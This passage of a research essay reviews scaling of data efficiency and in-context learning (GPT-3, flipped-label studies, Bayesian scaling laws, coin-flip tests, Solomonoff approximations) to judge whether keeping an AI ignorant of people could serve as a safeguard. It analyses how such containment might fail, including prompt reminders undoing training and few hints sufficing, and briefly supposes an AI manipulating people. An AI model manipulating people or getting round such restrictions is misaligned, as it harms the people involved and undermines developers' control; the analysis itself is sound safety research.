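Most improvements still look like multiplying the amount of text by a constant. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with random words hidden, which makes memorising harder. This helped as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text at each budget between 200 and 400 million tokens. Those budgets cover a narrow range, but the multiplier shows no sign of growing rapidly.

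Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, improved a scaling exponent by adding layers to a model partway through training and changing how information passes between blocks of layers. As the computing budget grew a hundredfold, the saving in computing power over a standard design rose from 1.30-fold to 1.55-fold. A model trained with eight times the largest of those budgets saved about 1.8-fold and did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted.

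This exponent describes how loss falls with computing power when fresh text is plentiful. It doesn't show that the new design learns more from each token, and the best recipes for growing models used 7 or 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 5 in the standard recipe. Chen and colleagues also ran tests on 100 million tokens repeated ten times. A model that passed information through the same layers several times needed 2.2 times less computing power to match the best loss of a carefully tuned standard model. They didn't vary the amount of unique text to see whether the data curve had become steeper. As of late 2026, I know of no method that has clearly improved the exponent for data.

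### What an approach to the ideal would look like

The shared exponent could mean that all these methods have the same weakness, or it could come from the text itself. A theory of learning by Eric Michaud, on which Xu and colleagues built their formula, shows how text alone could set the exponent. Suppose predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and facts, and the k-th most common appears with a frequency proportional to 1 / k^(1+s). Suppose also that a learner acquires each one after meeting it τ times. The reducible loss is then proportional to

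(τ / D)^(s/(1+s))

The exponent depends only on s, which measures how quickly skills become rare. Halving τ has the same effect as doubling the text, so any method that lowers τ in effect multiplies the amount of text by a constant. The largest possible multiplier is τ itself, for a learner that needs to meet each skill only once.

If this picture is roughly right, today's learners could get very close to the best possible learner of this kind without their curves ever becoming steeper, so parallel curves don't prove that they are far from ideal. A sign that they were close would be quite different methods no longer adding to one another and settling at the same loss on the same text, which hasn't happened. Ensembles improved on tuned weight decay, copies that learn from one another improved on ensembles, and hiding words improved on tuned weight decay in separate experiments. The slow gain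 from 12 to 12.9 probably reflects the limit of q0 rather than the limit of what can be learned from 100 million tokens.

An ideal inducer could also work out a rare fact from common ones without ever encountering it, which the theory doesn't account for. Inferring people from a technical library would require this ability. The more such a learner knew, the more it could derive, so its multiplier should grow with the library. A data curve that became steadily steeper would be the best evidence from this kind of experiment that real systems had begun to reason this way, but the curves measured so far run parallel.

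A constant multiplier still weakens the plan to keep an AI ignorant of people. With a tenfold multiplier, a model learns about as much from a technical library as it would have learned before from one ten times larger. If designers relied on making traces of people in the data ten times rarer, a better training method could cancel that protection even if the data stayed the same.

The multiplier is an average, so it may not apply to any particular trace. Xu and colleagues trained their largest model with and without hiding words. Hiding words lowered the average loss by only 0.03 nats, but predictions improved by at least one nat for 6.6% of tokens and worsened by at least one nat for 5.4%. A method equivalent to ten times the text on average could therefore help much more or much less with the few tokens that depend on knowing about people.

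## Learning from examples in the prompt as models grow

After training, a language model can still learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. A few solved examples are often enough for it to start doing a task correctly, whereas training can take thousands. If larger models need fewer examples, they may also need fewer hints to work out something their designers left out of the training data.

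### The GPT-3 curves

OpenAI made the first large measurement of this ability in 2020 with GPT-3, which it trained in eight sizes. In one task, the model sees a word with a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and has to recover the original, "succession". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives these scores on 10,000 common words:

| Parameters | Correct after one example | Correct after 100 examples |
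|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| 13 billion | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 45.4% | 67.2% |

The largest model did better after one example than the 13-billion-parameter model did after 100, making it more than 100 times as data-efficient, measured in examples. The paper concludes from this and similar curves that larger models use the information in a prompt more efficiently. Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy without examples rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with examples rose faster.

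Size did not help with every task. When the word was spelled backwards, the largest model got fewer than 1 in 200 right, whether it was given one example or 100. An ideal inducer would probably learn this rule from a few examples, because a very short program can reverse a word. GPT-3 struggles partly because it processes text in tokens, which usually contain several letters, so it needs each token's spelling before it can rearrange the letters.

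The same problem affects the task with the inserted symbols, because a larger model may be better at spelling. If two models learn equally fast from the prompt, each needing only one example to start deleting the symbols, the one that spells better will still score higher.

### Learning a task or recognising one

A steeper curve can therefore mean that a model is better at learning new tasks, or at recognising and performing tasks it met in training. GPT-3's results on addition look mostly like recognition. The largest model answered 76.9% of two-digit sums correctly with no examples and 99.6% with one. A single example can show what kind of answer is wanted, but it can't teach addition. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with 50. If the examples had been teaching it to add, 50 should have worked better than one.

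The largest model seems to have learned a method of addition in training and to have used the prompt mainly to identify when to apply it. The models had not simply memorised the answers, since a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test found only 17, and the largest model made mistakes such as failing to carry a one.

Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely hurts performance. Random labels should have made a model fail if it relied on the examples to learn, for instance, which reviews count as positive. The result suggests that the models could already classify reviews and needed the examples only for the format and the list of possible labels.

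The GPT-3 paper describes a spectrum between learning a new task from the prompt and recognizing a task from training. The model must learn to translate during training, but unscrambling words is more likely to be new to it. The paper adds that it isn't clear which tasks people learn from scratch either.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2023) tried to separate learning from examples in the prompt from reliance on prior knowledge. They did this by making what the models knew from training misleading or less useful. In one experiment, they reversed the labels in the prompt, so that a positive film review was marked "negative" and a negative one "positive". Each prompt had 16 examples of each label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the reversal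 would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would score zero.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Since it made mistakes even with normal labels, a complete reversal would have lowered its accuracy to about 9.7%, so it went roughly 84% of the way. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, because the examples disrupted their usual labeling without teaching them the reversed rule.

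Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override knowledge from training. But they class even the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, as small because it behaved like the small ones, which makes the conclusion partly true by definition. OpenAI also hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002, which was trained differently. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size. The larger ones followed the reversed labels in the prompt more closely, and their accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31%. After Google trained the same models to follow instructions, none of them fell below chance, so further training can remove an ability that models gained with size.

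An ideal reasoner would have switched to the reversed labels much sooner than GPT-3, which still performed at about chance after 32 examples. Suppose the reasoner starts out thinking the normal labels are a million times more likely than reversed ones, and expects whichever rule is correct to match about 90% of the examples. Each reversed example then makes the reversed rule nine times more likely relative to the normal one, so seven examples are enough to overcome the initial odds.

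The other experiment used meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when these words replaced the familiar labels, and large models gained more from extra examples. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

This is good evidence that larger models rely more on how inputs and labels are paired. It is weaker evidence that they can learn new concepts, because a model that already distinguishes praise from criticism only has to work out which of them "foo" stands for. A test with numbers comes closer to requiring a new concept. The prompt contained 32 points, each a list of 16 whole numbers, and the model had to work out a hidden rule that divided them into two groups. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family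 beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Even a perfect learner would make some mistakes, since 32 points don't determine the rule exactly.

### Prior knowledge and learning speed in one formula

Bayes' rule gives a more precise way to separate what a model knew beforehand from how fast it learns. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as choosing among tasks it already knows. Their formula predicts the probability it gives to the right answer after n examples:

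p(n) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn + 1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn), summed over every task m

Here ρₘ is the probability the model assigns to task m before it is given any examples, and Pₘ is the probability of the right answer if m is the task. K is an efficiency coefficient that measures how much the model learns from each example. A model with K = 2 learns as much from four examples as a model with K = 1 learns from eight, so the ratio of two models' K values is a data-efficiency multiplier for prompts.

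Suppose the model is choosing between two tasks. The right one gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one gives it 0.3, so with K = 1 each example triples the odds in favour of the right task. If the model starts with 1% confidence in the right task, its confidence rises to 45% after four examples and 98.5% after eight. Doubling K halves the number of examples needed to reach each level. With K still at 1, raising the starting confidence from 1% to 10% saves about 2.2 examples, whichever level the model has to reach. A model that performs the right task better, with a higher P, also ends up with a higher score. A larger model's curve could be steeper or higher for any of these reasons, but only a higher K means that it learns more from each example.

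Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to small transformers, with 8 to 114 million parameters, trained on artificial sequences from five random processes. Every model got about the same amount of computing power. Models with one or two layers learned nothing from examples. In the others, K rose roughly in line with the length of each example, and the effect was strongest in the larger models. All the models with between 4 and 16 layers had almost the same loss on unseen sequences, from 1.330 to 1.333, so lower loss can't explain the difference. In the 2020 scaling experiments, by contrast, models with the same loss generalised about equally well. The new result suggests that size can improve learning from a prompt in ways that average loss doesn't reveal, at least in these tiny models.

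They also tested seven real language models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The formula fitted about as well as three alternatives, two of which were power laws with no Bayesian reasoning behind them. Its average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for the alternatives. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their evidence from the real models is how well the formula fits, not any trend in K, so it doesn't establish that larger language models learn more from each example.

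Further training can change a model's predictions without erasing what it learned earlier. Arora and colleagues trained their small models further on just one of the five processes. Moderate amounts of this training raised the probability the models gave to that process but left what they had learned about the other four largely intact. Enough examples of another process could then make the models use what they had learned about it. Training a system to ignore people is therefore much weaker than never teaching it about them, since a few reminders in a prompt may undo the training.

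### Invented rules and newer models

Newly invented rules give a cleaner test of learning, because they can't have appeared in a model's training data. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to infer the change from up to 512 worked examples. With no examples, models scored around 20%, because the ordinary answer happened to be right that often. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off. Two small models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 32.7%, then got sharply worse after 128 examples.

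So a frontier model of 2025 could learn at least some artificial rules from a few dozen examples. It is harder to judge how much of that was due to size. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so they can test a possible rule against the examples. The small Qwen models also come from a different company and had different training.

A model can learn from examples in its prompt without being trained on human language. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA sequences, on rules that turn one string of ones and zeros into another. Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. With 128 examples, the versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters both got more than 40% right, and Qwen3, a language model with 14 billion parameters,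 got nearly 35%. Always giving the most common answer in the prompt did worse than both Evo2 and Qwen3 and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have learned how the output depends on the input.

Evo2 improved a lot between 1 and 7 billion parameters, but its curves for 7 and 40 billion were almost indistinguishable. Both models were far from solving the task, so the larger one had plenty of room to do better. On this task, at least, a nearly sixfold increase in size hardly changed how much the model learned from each example.

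Larger models had a clearer advantage in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tested five families of models that read text and images. It compared versions with roughly 4 and 30 billion parameters on up to 32 examples. The larger versions generally gained more from extra examples and sometimes kept those gains better. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters improved with 4 examples but did worse with 16, while the version with 27 billion kept most of its improvement. One possible reason is that small models handle long prompts poorly, and prompts with 16 or 32 illustrated examples can exceed 100,000 tokens.

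### When more examples or more parameters don't help

Larger models don't always benefit more from examples, even within one model family. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions whose options were labeled with letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. They measured how often the models answered with the right kind of label. Adding three examples to the prompt helped Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters but not those with 0.5, 7 or 14 billion.

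This test provides little evidence about learning new rules, since every model had surely seen letters and Roman numerals in training. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also had little room to improve because they already used the right labels about 95% of the time. But that doesn't fully explain their results, because the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 86% after it saw the examples. Lim and Lim also compressed the models to fit on a single graphics card, which may have affected some sizes more than others.

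Very long prompts can worsen the performance of larger models too. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose with the first examples and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. A model with 14 billion parameters did consistently better than one with 7 billion, but its performance also declined. An ideal reasoner's predictions would never get worse on average when given more relevant examples, so this decline is direct evidence that these models fail to use information in their prompts.

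Examples also vary in how much information they give a model. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that most of the improvement came within the first 8 examples, but that some single examples made a model perform worse than no examples at all. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose sets of 4 to 128 examples that would teach a small model roughly what a full training set would. These sets beat random ones by about 4% on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A multiplier measured with one set of examples may therefore not hold for another.

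### What a model without data about people would lack

Models learn quickly from a prompt mainly because they have already learned most of what they need during training. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three examples in a prompt worked as well as further training on 5,000 examples. Three examples contain far too little information to teach most language tasks from scratch, so the model must have already known nearly everything it needed.

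In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculated how many examples prior knowledge can replace. A predictor has to estimate five unknown numbers from noisy examples, and a description gives each number to within about 0.1. If the predictor uses only the description, its squared error is 5 × 0.1², or 0.05. If it uses only t examples and starts with almost no prior knowledge, its squared error is 5 / (t − 6). The two errors are equal when t is 106, so the description is worth 106 examples.

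A description that covers only three of the five numbers is worth 3.2 examples at first, because nearly all the error comes from the two it leaves out. A system trained only on technical data would be in a similar position, with excellent prior knowledge of physics and very little of human motives. If a user writes, "Sorry, one more change before my boss sees it," a model trained on the web can infer that the user is worried about being judged by someone with power over them. A system with no data about people might learn that "sorry" often comes before a revised request, without learning anything about embarrassment or authority.

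However, the partial description becomes more useful as the predictor sees more examples. After 100 examples, it is as useful as 44 more, because the predictor can use all the new evidence to estimate the two missing numbers. Likewise, a system that understands the engineering in a request very well could attribute whatever the engineering doesn't explain to the person who wrote the request.

Such a system might also guess what its makers are like from general principles, such as what evolution tends to favour. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a detailed description with a 10% chance of being about the wrong task is worth only about 4.7 examples at first, compared with 106 for a reliable one. After 100 examples have helped to check the uncertain description, its value rises to 83.5 examples. A speculative theory of human psychology would therefore be of little use to a system that had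 never dealt with people, but it could become very useful after many conversations.

How quickly the system could catch up depends on whether it can form the right idea at all. In Arora's formula, a low starting probability is a small obstacle. If each trace of people makes the right account of them three times more likely relative to its rivals, 13 traces are enough to overcome odds of a million to one, and even if each makes it only 1% more likely, about 1,400 are enough. But if the account isn't among the possibilities the system can consider, its starting probability is zero and no number of traces will raise it. Evo2 learned rules for strings of ones and zeros without any training on human text, so a model can learn new patterns without such text. Those rules are far simpler than an account of what people want and fear, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model could build such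 an account from a prompt.

Designers have some control over how many traces accumulate. A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless it can keep notes or its developer trains it on past conversations. Keeping conversations short and separate would therefore make it hard for a model to combine 1,400 weak hints, but would do much less to prevent an inference that takes only 13 strong ones.

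## Neural networks tested against predictors known to be optimal

The estimates of 13 strong hints or 1,400 weak ones assume that a system learns as much from each hint as Bayes' rule allows. Real networks may learn less. On some problems, researchers can calculate the best possible prediction and directly measure how far a network falls short of it, though these problems are much simpler than inferring people from a technical library.

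### Learning random curves

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, tested networks on curve fitting. Each prompt contains noisy points from an unknown curve, and the network has to predict the curve's height at a new position. To make each curve, they picked a whole number m from 1 to 10 and added m pairs of sine and cosine waves with random heights. The network therefore has to work out both the number of waves and the height of each.

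The optimal method is Bayesian model averaging. For each possible m, it fits a curve to the points so far. It then averages the ten predictions, weighting each by the probability that its m is correct. Because this method is based on the exact process that generated the curves, no other method can have a lower expected squared error, however many points the prompt contains.

The networks had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but only about 9 million parameters. Joo and Klabjan trained a separate network for each of nine combinations of noise level and wave height, using 64 million prompts of up to 50 points. The networks learned nothing else, so the test measures how well in-context learning works when a network has been trained for exactly the task it will face.

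The comparison divides the number of points a network needed to reach a given accuracy by the number the optimal method needed. At modest accuracy, which took about 19 points on average, the ratio was at most 1.1. It rose to about 1.2 at higher accuracy and to about 1.45 near the best accuracy the networks reached with 100 points.

These ratios leave out accuracy levels that the networks never reached. Joo and Klabjan also compared the networks with standard statistical methods that choose a single value of m, and the networks beat all of them when points were few. At the highest levels of accuracy, though, the networks still had not caught up in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many points.

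A ratio of 1.45 would be a poor safeguard. It would turn 13 strong hints into 19 and 1,400 weak ones into about 2,000.

### Would a larger network close the gap?

Joo and Klabjan argue that the rising ratio is inherent to in-context learning. They divide a network's error into three parts. Noise sets a minimum that no method can get below. Uncertainty about the curve adds error that even the optimal method makes, but that shrinks as points accumulate. The rest is excess error, which comes from the network falling short of the optimal method. In their tests, the excess error stopped shrinking after the first few points.

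A network whose error exceeds the optimal method's by a constant amount needs more extra data as the accuracy target rises. Suppose the optimal method's error after t points, excluding noise, is 2/t, so it reaches 0.10 after 20 points. A network whose error is always 0.02 higher needs 25 points to reach 0.10, because 2/t must fall to 0.08.

| Target error | Points for the optimal method | Points with an excess of 0.02 | Points with an excess of 0.01 |
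|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| 0.02 | 100 | never reaches it | 200 |

Their theorem generalises this. If the excess never falls below a fixed amount, the number of extra points a network needs must keep growing as the target gets stricter. The exceptions are when the excess is smaller than the gain from one more point, or when later points are almost as informative as earlier ones. Neither is likely to hold for long, because most learning has diminishing returns.

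The theorem doesn't prove that larger networks will have the same problem, because it assumes the fixed excess. Joo and Klabjan tested the effect of size in one of the nine settings by halving, doubling and tripling the network's width and its numbers of layers and attention heads. If all three grew together, the largest network had about 27 times as many parameters as the standard one. Larger networks had a smaller excess, but it still levelled off instead of falling towards zero.

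So in this experiment, increasing the networks' size moved them from the third column of the table towards the fourth. That narrows the gap at any accuracy both networks can reach, though some gap remains in the limit. An AI doesn't need a perfect model of people to manipulate them, so the gap at moderate accuracy matters more for safety than the gap in the limit. Joo and Klabjan add that scaling laws make each further reduction in the excess expensive. But developers have paid for such improvements for years.

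### Coin flips

Large language models are harder to test this way because nobody knows the optimal predictions for web text. Coin flips avoid this problem because the optimal prediction can be calculated. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next flip after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) / (n + 2). For example, after 20 heads in 80 flips, it is 21/82, or about 26%.

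*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with up to 8 billion parameters on predicting coin flips. Before seeing any flips, every model leaned towards heads. Models without instruction training usually gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips were enough to improve the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not bring Meta's Llama 3.1 all the way to the right answer.

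Gupta and colleagues then used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which older flips count for less. In Llama 3.1, the weight of each earlier flip fell by about 12% with every new one, so the model was in effect using only about the last eight flips. OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was using fewer than two. A sensible reasoner who suspected the coin might change would also discount old flips, but not that steeply for a coin that keeps its bias for 50 flips.

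Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the models' starting assumptions rather than to how they update. The models' short memories suggest that flawed updating also contributes. A model that in effect uses only its last eight pieces of evidence cannot combine 1,400 weak hints, however long its prompt.

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but their performance on the coin test hardly changed with size. The largest model mostly did worse than the smaller ones.

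A later test had more mixed results. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models distinguished more clearly between coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. But they often overreacted, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the correct answer was far from either. The smaller models reacted too little, and their probabilities stayed near 0.5.

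The wording of the prompt may explain some of the overreaction. The prompt asked each model to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is heads. A model that has learned to give the most likely answer would put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models could infer a film viewer's type from their ratings. The prompt described four types of viewer by their average ratings, then gave 50 ratings from one viewer, with the films' titles and genres replaced by anonymous labels. Larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of how the viewer would rate another film. An ideal reasoner would use everything it had inferred about the viewer. The models also didn't have to come up with the four types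 themselves.

### Beliefs that should not drift

Researchers can also check whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with a rule called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 69%. It then invents another 25 flips and gives its probability again. That probability may go up or down in any one run, but its average over many runs should still be 69%, because the model can't learn anything about the coin from flips it made up.

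Most of the models passed this test with 25 invented flips. They failed more often with 100, and nearly all failed a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Small errors can build up over a long sequence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100.

The more capable models broke the rule more often. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3 model. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may have harmed the newer models' consistency. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. The researchers also found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty from extra data more slowly than a Bayesian reasoner would, which means the models learned less from each example.

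The clearest evidence that size helps comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which tested models from five families before any instruction training. Larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely when they updated their probabilities on new evidence.

Consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A model that gave heads a probability of 69% regardless of the data would pass the martingale test without learning anything. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a test of this kind to ordinary questions, and measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct.

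These tests suggest that size makes language models more responsive to evidence and perhaps more consistent, but the tests don't show models getting steadily closer to the Bayesian answer as they grow. They also measure only a model's immediate response. Current frontier models can write out their reasoning or run code, so they could calculate (h + 1) / (n + 2). That removes the gap when a model knows which calculation to do, but it helps much less with a hint in a table of cabin pressures, because the model first has to notice that there is something to calculate.

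### Networks trained on random programs

The curves and coin flips are each generated by a single simple process, whereas Solomonoff induction must predict data from any computable process. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to imitate it.

Their method relies on the fact that the outputs of random programs are samples from Solomonoff's distribution. If you feed random bits to a general-purpose computer, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is exactly the weight that Solomonoff induction gives it. A network with unlimited capacity and data that learned to predict those outputs as well as possible would become a Solomonoff inducer.

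In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues had to cut off programs that ran too long, so they ran each one for at most 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. The programs were in a tiny language with seven instructions. Most random programs do nothing of interest, so they changed the sampling to favour ones that do, which raised the yield 137-fold. They proved that such a change needn't make the ideal predictor any less universal.

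They also trained networks on two other kinds of data. One was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The other was strings of ones and zeros in which the probability of the next digit depends on the last few digits, and how many of them matter varies from place to place. Context Tree Weighting is an efficient optimal predictor for these strings. It averages over all the possible patterns of dependence up to a maximum length.

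The experiments covered five network designs in three sizes. The smallest transformer had 2 layers and a width of 16. The largest had 6 layers, a width of 256, and at most a few million parameters. Each network trained on about 16 billion symbols.

Larger networks generally did better on all three kinds of data. On the strings of ones and zeros, the largest transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, came close. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that making a network larger can lead to near-ideal inference.

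It also counts against the idea that in-context learning always leaves a visible gap. The two results may still be compatible, because Grau-Moya and colleagues compared total losses over a whole sequence, where a small excess near the end would be hard to see, whereas Joo and Klabjan looked at how many examples it takes to reach high accuracy.

The networks matched the optimal predictor only at the lengths they were trained on. When the strings were 1,024 digits long instead of 256, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. An ideal inducer would have become more accurate as the string went on. The optimal method for these strings also takes little computation, so a small network can learn to carry it out.

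Predicting the output of random programs is a harder test, and it is unknown how close the networks came to the ideal. The Solomonoff predictor can't be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. They calculated the bound from the length of the program that generated each output, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks beat this bound, which is a real achievement because they never saw the programs. But the bound is loose, because a shorter program may produce the same output and many different programs may add to the output's probability. The Solomonoff predictor could therefore have a far lower loss than any of the networks.

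The most relevant test for an AI kept ignorant of people was whether networks trained only on random programs could predict the other two kinds of data. They did better than random guessing on both, but Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the transformers' gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks as small. The networks had learned some reusable patterns but nothing close to a universal method, since a true Solomonoff inducer would learn any of those tasks after a limited number of errors.

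The networks may fall short of the ideal partly because they have too few layers. A program can run for 1,000 steps, while the largest transformer tested has six layers to work out each symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that, without shortcuts, a network imitating such a program would need about one layer per program step. Transformers do find shortcuts for some simple machines, and writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation. So larger models that reason at length should get closer to the ideal than these networks did, though the experiments can't show how much closer.

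### What a small average gap can hide

All these networks are approximations, and developers usually judge an approximation by its average loss. In October 2026, Li and Teng proved how much of the ideal predictor's performance an approximation retains when its average loss is close to the best possible. Their work includes no experiments.

They assume a list of environments, each a process that generates sequences. Environment μ has a weight w, which is the probability that a training sequence comes from it. The ideal predictor knows the whole list and the weights but not which environment it is in. A learned predictor's total loss over a sequence, averaged over all the environments, is at most η bits higher than the ideal's. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) Two results follow:

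average excess squared error ≤ 0.69 × η

total squared error in μ ≤ 1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first result guarantees that a small gap in average loss means a small excess in average error. The second gives a much weaker guarantee for rare environments, because the ideal predictor's own error there grows only with log₂(1/w), while the error that approximation can add grows with 1/w.

Suppose there are two environments. Engineering documents that say nothing about people have a weight of 0.99, and documents in which human motives matter have a weight of 0.01. A learned predictor matches the ideal on the first kind but loses an extra 5 bits on each document of the second kind. The average gap is

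0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 bits per document

A predictor that guesses blindly at five yes-or-no questions loses five bits more than an ideal predictor that knows the answers. If five facts about people matter in one document in 100, a predictor could be ignorant of all five and its average loss would rise by only 0.05 bits per document. For documents of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00005 bits per token.

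The rarer the environment, the more the same average can hide:

| Weight of the rare environment | Bits the ideal predictor may lose before recognising it | Extra bits that an average gap of 0.05 can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 500 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 50,000 |

Li and Teng proved that the 1/w term is unavoidable by constructing predictors that fail in this way. They take an environment whose sequences begin with a distinctive opening, which has a probability of only q across the training data. They change the ideal predictor so that it guesses at random for the N symbols after this opening. The change adds at most q × N bits to the average loss, because the opening is rare. In the rare environment, though, the opening always appears, so the predictor gets about half of the N symbols wrong. If q is one in a thousand and the permitted gap is 0.05 bits, N can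 be 50.

In practice, the permitted gap is much larger than 0.05 bits. Two runs of the same model in the 2020 scaling experiments differed by about 0.02 nats per token, or about 29 bits over 1,000 tokens. If η is 29, the extra loss on a subject with a weight of 0.01 could reach 2,900 bits, about a good language model's entire loss on a document of this length. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on what such a model might miss.

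For the same reason, people who want an AI to remain ignorant of a subject can't rely on the theorem. It shows that a predictor with excellent average loss may know almost nothing about a rare subject, but not that ordinary training produces such predictors. Another predictor with the same average loss could be nearly perfect on the rare subject and make its errors elsewhere.

Developers might remove a blind spot deliberately or by accident. Under the proof, if they raise a subject's share of the training data to λ, the limit on the extra error depends on η/λ instead of η/w. Li and Teng also suggest sorting the training data into categories and reducing the loss on the category where it is highest. A developer might do this only to make a technical model more reliable, but if one category depended on human behaviour, the model would also learn more about people, even though nobody had added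 data about them.

Li and Teng extend their results to predictors trained on a finite number of sequences, where the error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as sequences are added. The rate depends on the probability of the rarest possible sequence. Each sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of 2^(−100), so their proof gives a useful guarantee only after roughly 2^200 training sequences. Real networks do far better, presumably because they generalise from one sequence to another, which the proof doesn't account for.

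### Are language models approximations to Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that these models approximate Solomonoff induction. If this were true in a strong sense, it would support treating future systems as near-ideal reasoners.

Wan and Mei's proof starts from the link between prediction and compression. A language model can compress a text x into a short code, because tokens the model assigns high probability take few bits. A program that contains this code and instructions for decoding it can reproduce x. Wan and Mei add up 2^(−length) over a set of such programs and call the total M̄(x). Solomonoff's M(x) is the same sum over all programs that reproduce x, so M̄(x) can't be larger than M(x). Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the code and raises M̄(x). They conclude that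 training brings M̄ closer to M.

The inequality is correct, but it would hold for any compression method, including an ordinary zip program. In the 2022 contest to explain a mysterious file, zip reduced the file to about 10,000 bytes, which corresponds to a weight of around 2^(−80,000). The winning program took fewer than 500 characters, so the true weight is at least around 2^(−4,000). Zip's lower bound is therefore valid but too low by a factor of at least around 2^76,000. A better compressor would raise the bound, but without knowing M we couldn't tell whether it was close to the true weight.

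Wan and Mei also exclude the model's parameters from the program's length by building them into the reference computer. Solomonoff's theory allows any general-purpose computer, so this is legitimate, but it removes most of the result's meaning. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up more than a trillion bits. When those bits aren't counted, a program is "short" if the trained model can encode it in few bits. For a model that had never learned about people, explanations involving people could be very long.

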